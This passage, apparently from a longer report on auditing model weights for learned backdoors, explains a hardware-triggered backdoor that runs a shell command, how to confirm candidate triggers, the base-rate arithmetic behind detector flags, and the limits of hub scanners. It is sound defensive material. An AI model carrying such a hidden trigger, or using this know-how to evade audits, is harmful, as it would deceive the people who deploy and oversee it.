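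A backdoor can also depend on the hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes weights that behave normally on an Nvidia processor but run a shell command on an Apple one. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, and CertiK trained a neuron to suppress the command only on the Nvidia processor. The processor is in effect the trigger, so testing every possible prompt on the Nvidia machine could still miss the backdoor. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run.

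### Confirming a candidate trigger

To confirm a candidate trigger, the auditor needs to show that it produces the payload on most new prompts and that the payload is rare without it. The same string should have little effect on the base model, and similar strings should have little effect on the suspect model. These controls help exclude general jailbreaks.

Detecting payloads that only change how often something happens requires larger tests. Suppose 4 of 20 programs contain security holes without the candidate and 9 of 20 do with it. The rate has more than doubled, but a candidate with no effect would produce an increase at least this large by chance about 9% of the time. An auditor who tries ten candidates and keeps the best is even more likely to be misled. Retesting the best candidate on a few hundred new tasks would settle whether its effect is real.

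A candidate that passes these tests is a good reason to reject the model. Repair is a poor alternative when the base model is available. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

### How often a flag is correct

Suppose an auditor scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector that finds 88% of backdoors, about the rate of the leaked-text scanner on fixed outputs, will flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models. With a false positive rate of 1%, it will also flag 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 88 of the 1,087 flags, about 8%, are correct.

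The scanner's actual false positive rate could be much higher than 1%. Finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate *f* for which (1 − *f*)¹³ is at least 0.05, or up to about 21%. At that upper limit, the scan would produce about 20,600 false alarms, and only 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

An evaluator would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1%. For half of the detector's flags to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.09%, which would take about 3,400 clean models to show. The test models would also have to resemble the ones that auditors scan.

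Nobody knows how common backdoored weights are, and the chance that a flag is correct depends heavily on that rate. The five malicious models in Düzgün's scan amount to about 1.5 per million. If backdoored weights were equally rare, scanning all of Hugging Face with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 32,700 false alarms and four or five correct flags. But if an auditor already has reason to put the chance of a backdoor at one in 20, perhaps because the uploader lied about the base model, a flag from the same detector is correct 82% of the time.

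A second test to confirm flags can remove most of the false ones. If it confirms every backdoored model but only 1% of the falsely flagged ones, the 1,087 flags shrink to about 98, of which 88 are correct. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. The leaked-text scanner already checks whether its candidates change the model's behaviour, so repeating that check on the same prompts would add little.

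### What a clean scan means

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor, but only for the kinds the detector can find. With the same 88% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, a clean scan lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. If half of all backdoors have topic triggers or other features that the detector always misses, the probability falls only to about 1 in 1,800.

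A clean scan means only that the detector found no trigger of the kinds it looks for, in this exact file and on this hardware. The model may still have a backdoor, and for some specially constructed networks no efficient test could rule one out. Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one part of a wider defence. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine checks on a model's origin with input filtering and continuous monitoring.

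A clean scan may be enough for a model that drafts text for a person to read, but a coding agent with access to passwords needs restrictions on what it can do, no matter how many scans its model has passed.

### Released tools and scans on model hubs

Some tools for this work are public. Khilar has released code and notebooks that train the test models and reproduce the results. Hughes and colleagues have released their evaluation code and backdoored models, which an auditor could use to measure another detector's detection rate. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) provides 500 adapters and a detector that uses the same five statistics as Merenciano and colleagues and is 97% accurate. The detector compares each adapter with a set of clean ones, so it works best for base models that the set covers.

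Microsoft's announcement of the leaked-text scanner includes a contact address for people with a use for it, but no download link. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

Model hubs mostly scan for malicious code. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file each time someone uploads a change, so Red Hat overstates the problem when it complains that nobody scans a safetensors file for viruses before using it. However, a backdoor learned in training consists of ordinary numbers, which a malware scanner isn't designed to flag.

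Hugging Face also lists scans for pickle files and leaked secrets, and scans by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, its scanners flag models that run code while loading, then check whether the code is malicious. JFrog warns that it may flag a model that Hugging Face clears, or the reverse. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists a check of TensorFlow files for "architectural backdoors", which are hidden in a network's structure rather than its learned weights. None of the scans on Hugging Face's list specifically searches for learned backdoors, so a model can pass them all and still have one.

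Microsoft tests the most prominent models on its platform before release. *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* lists malware analysis and a vulnerability assessment among these tests. Microsoft has not announced that the platform also runs the leaked-text scanner.
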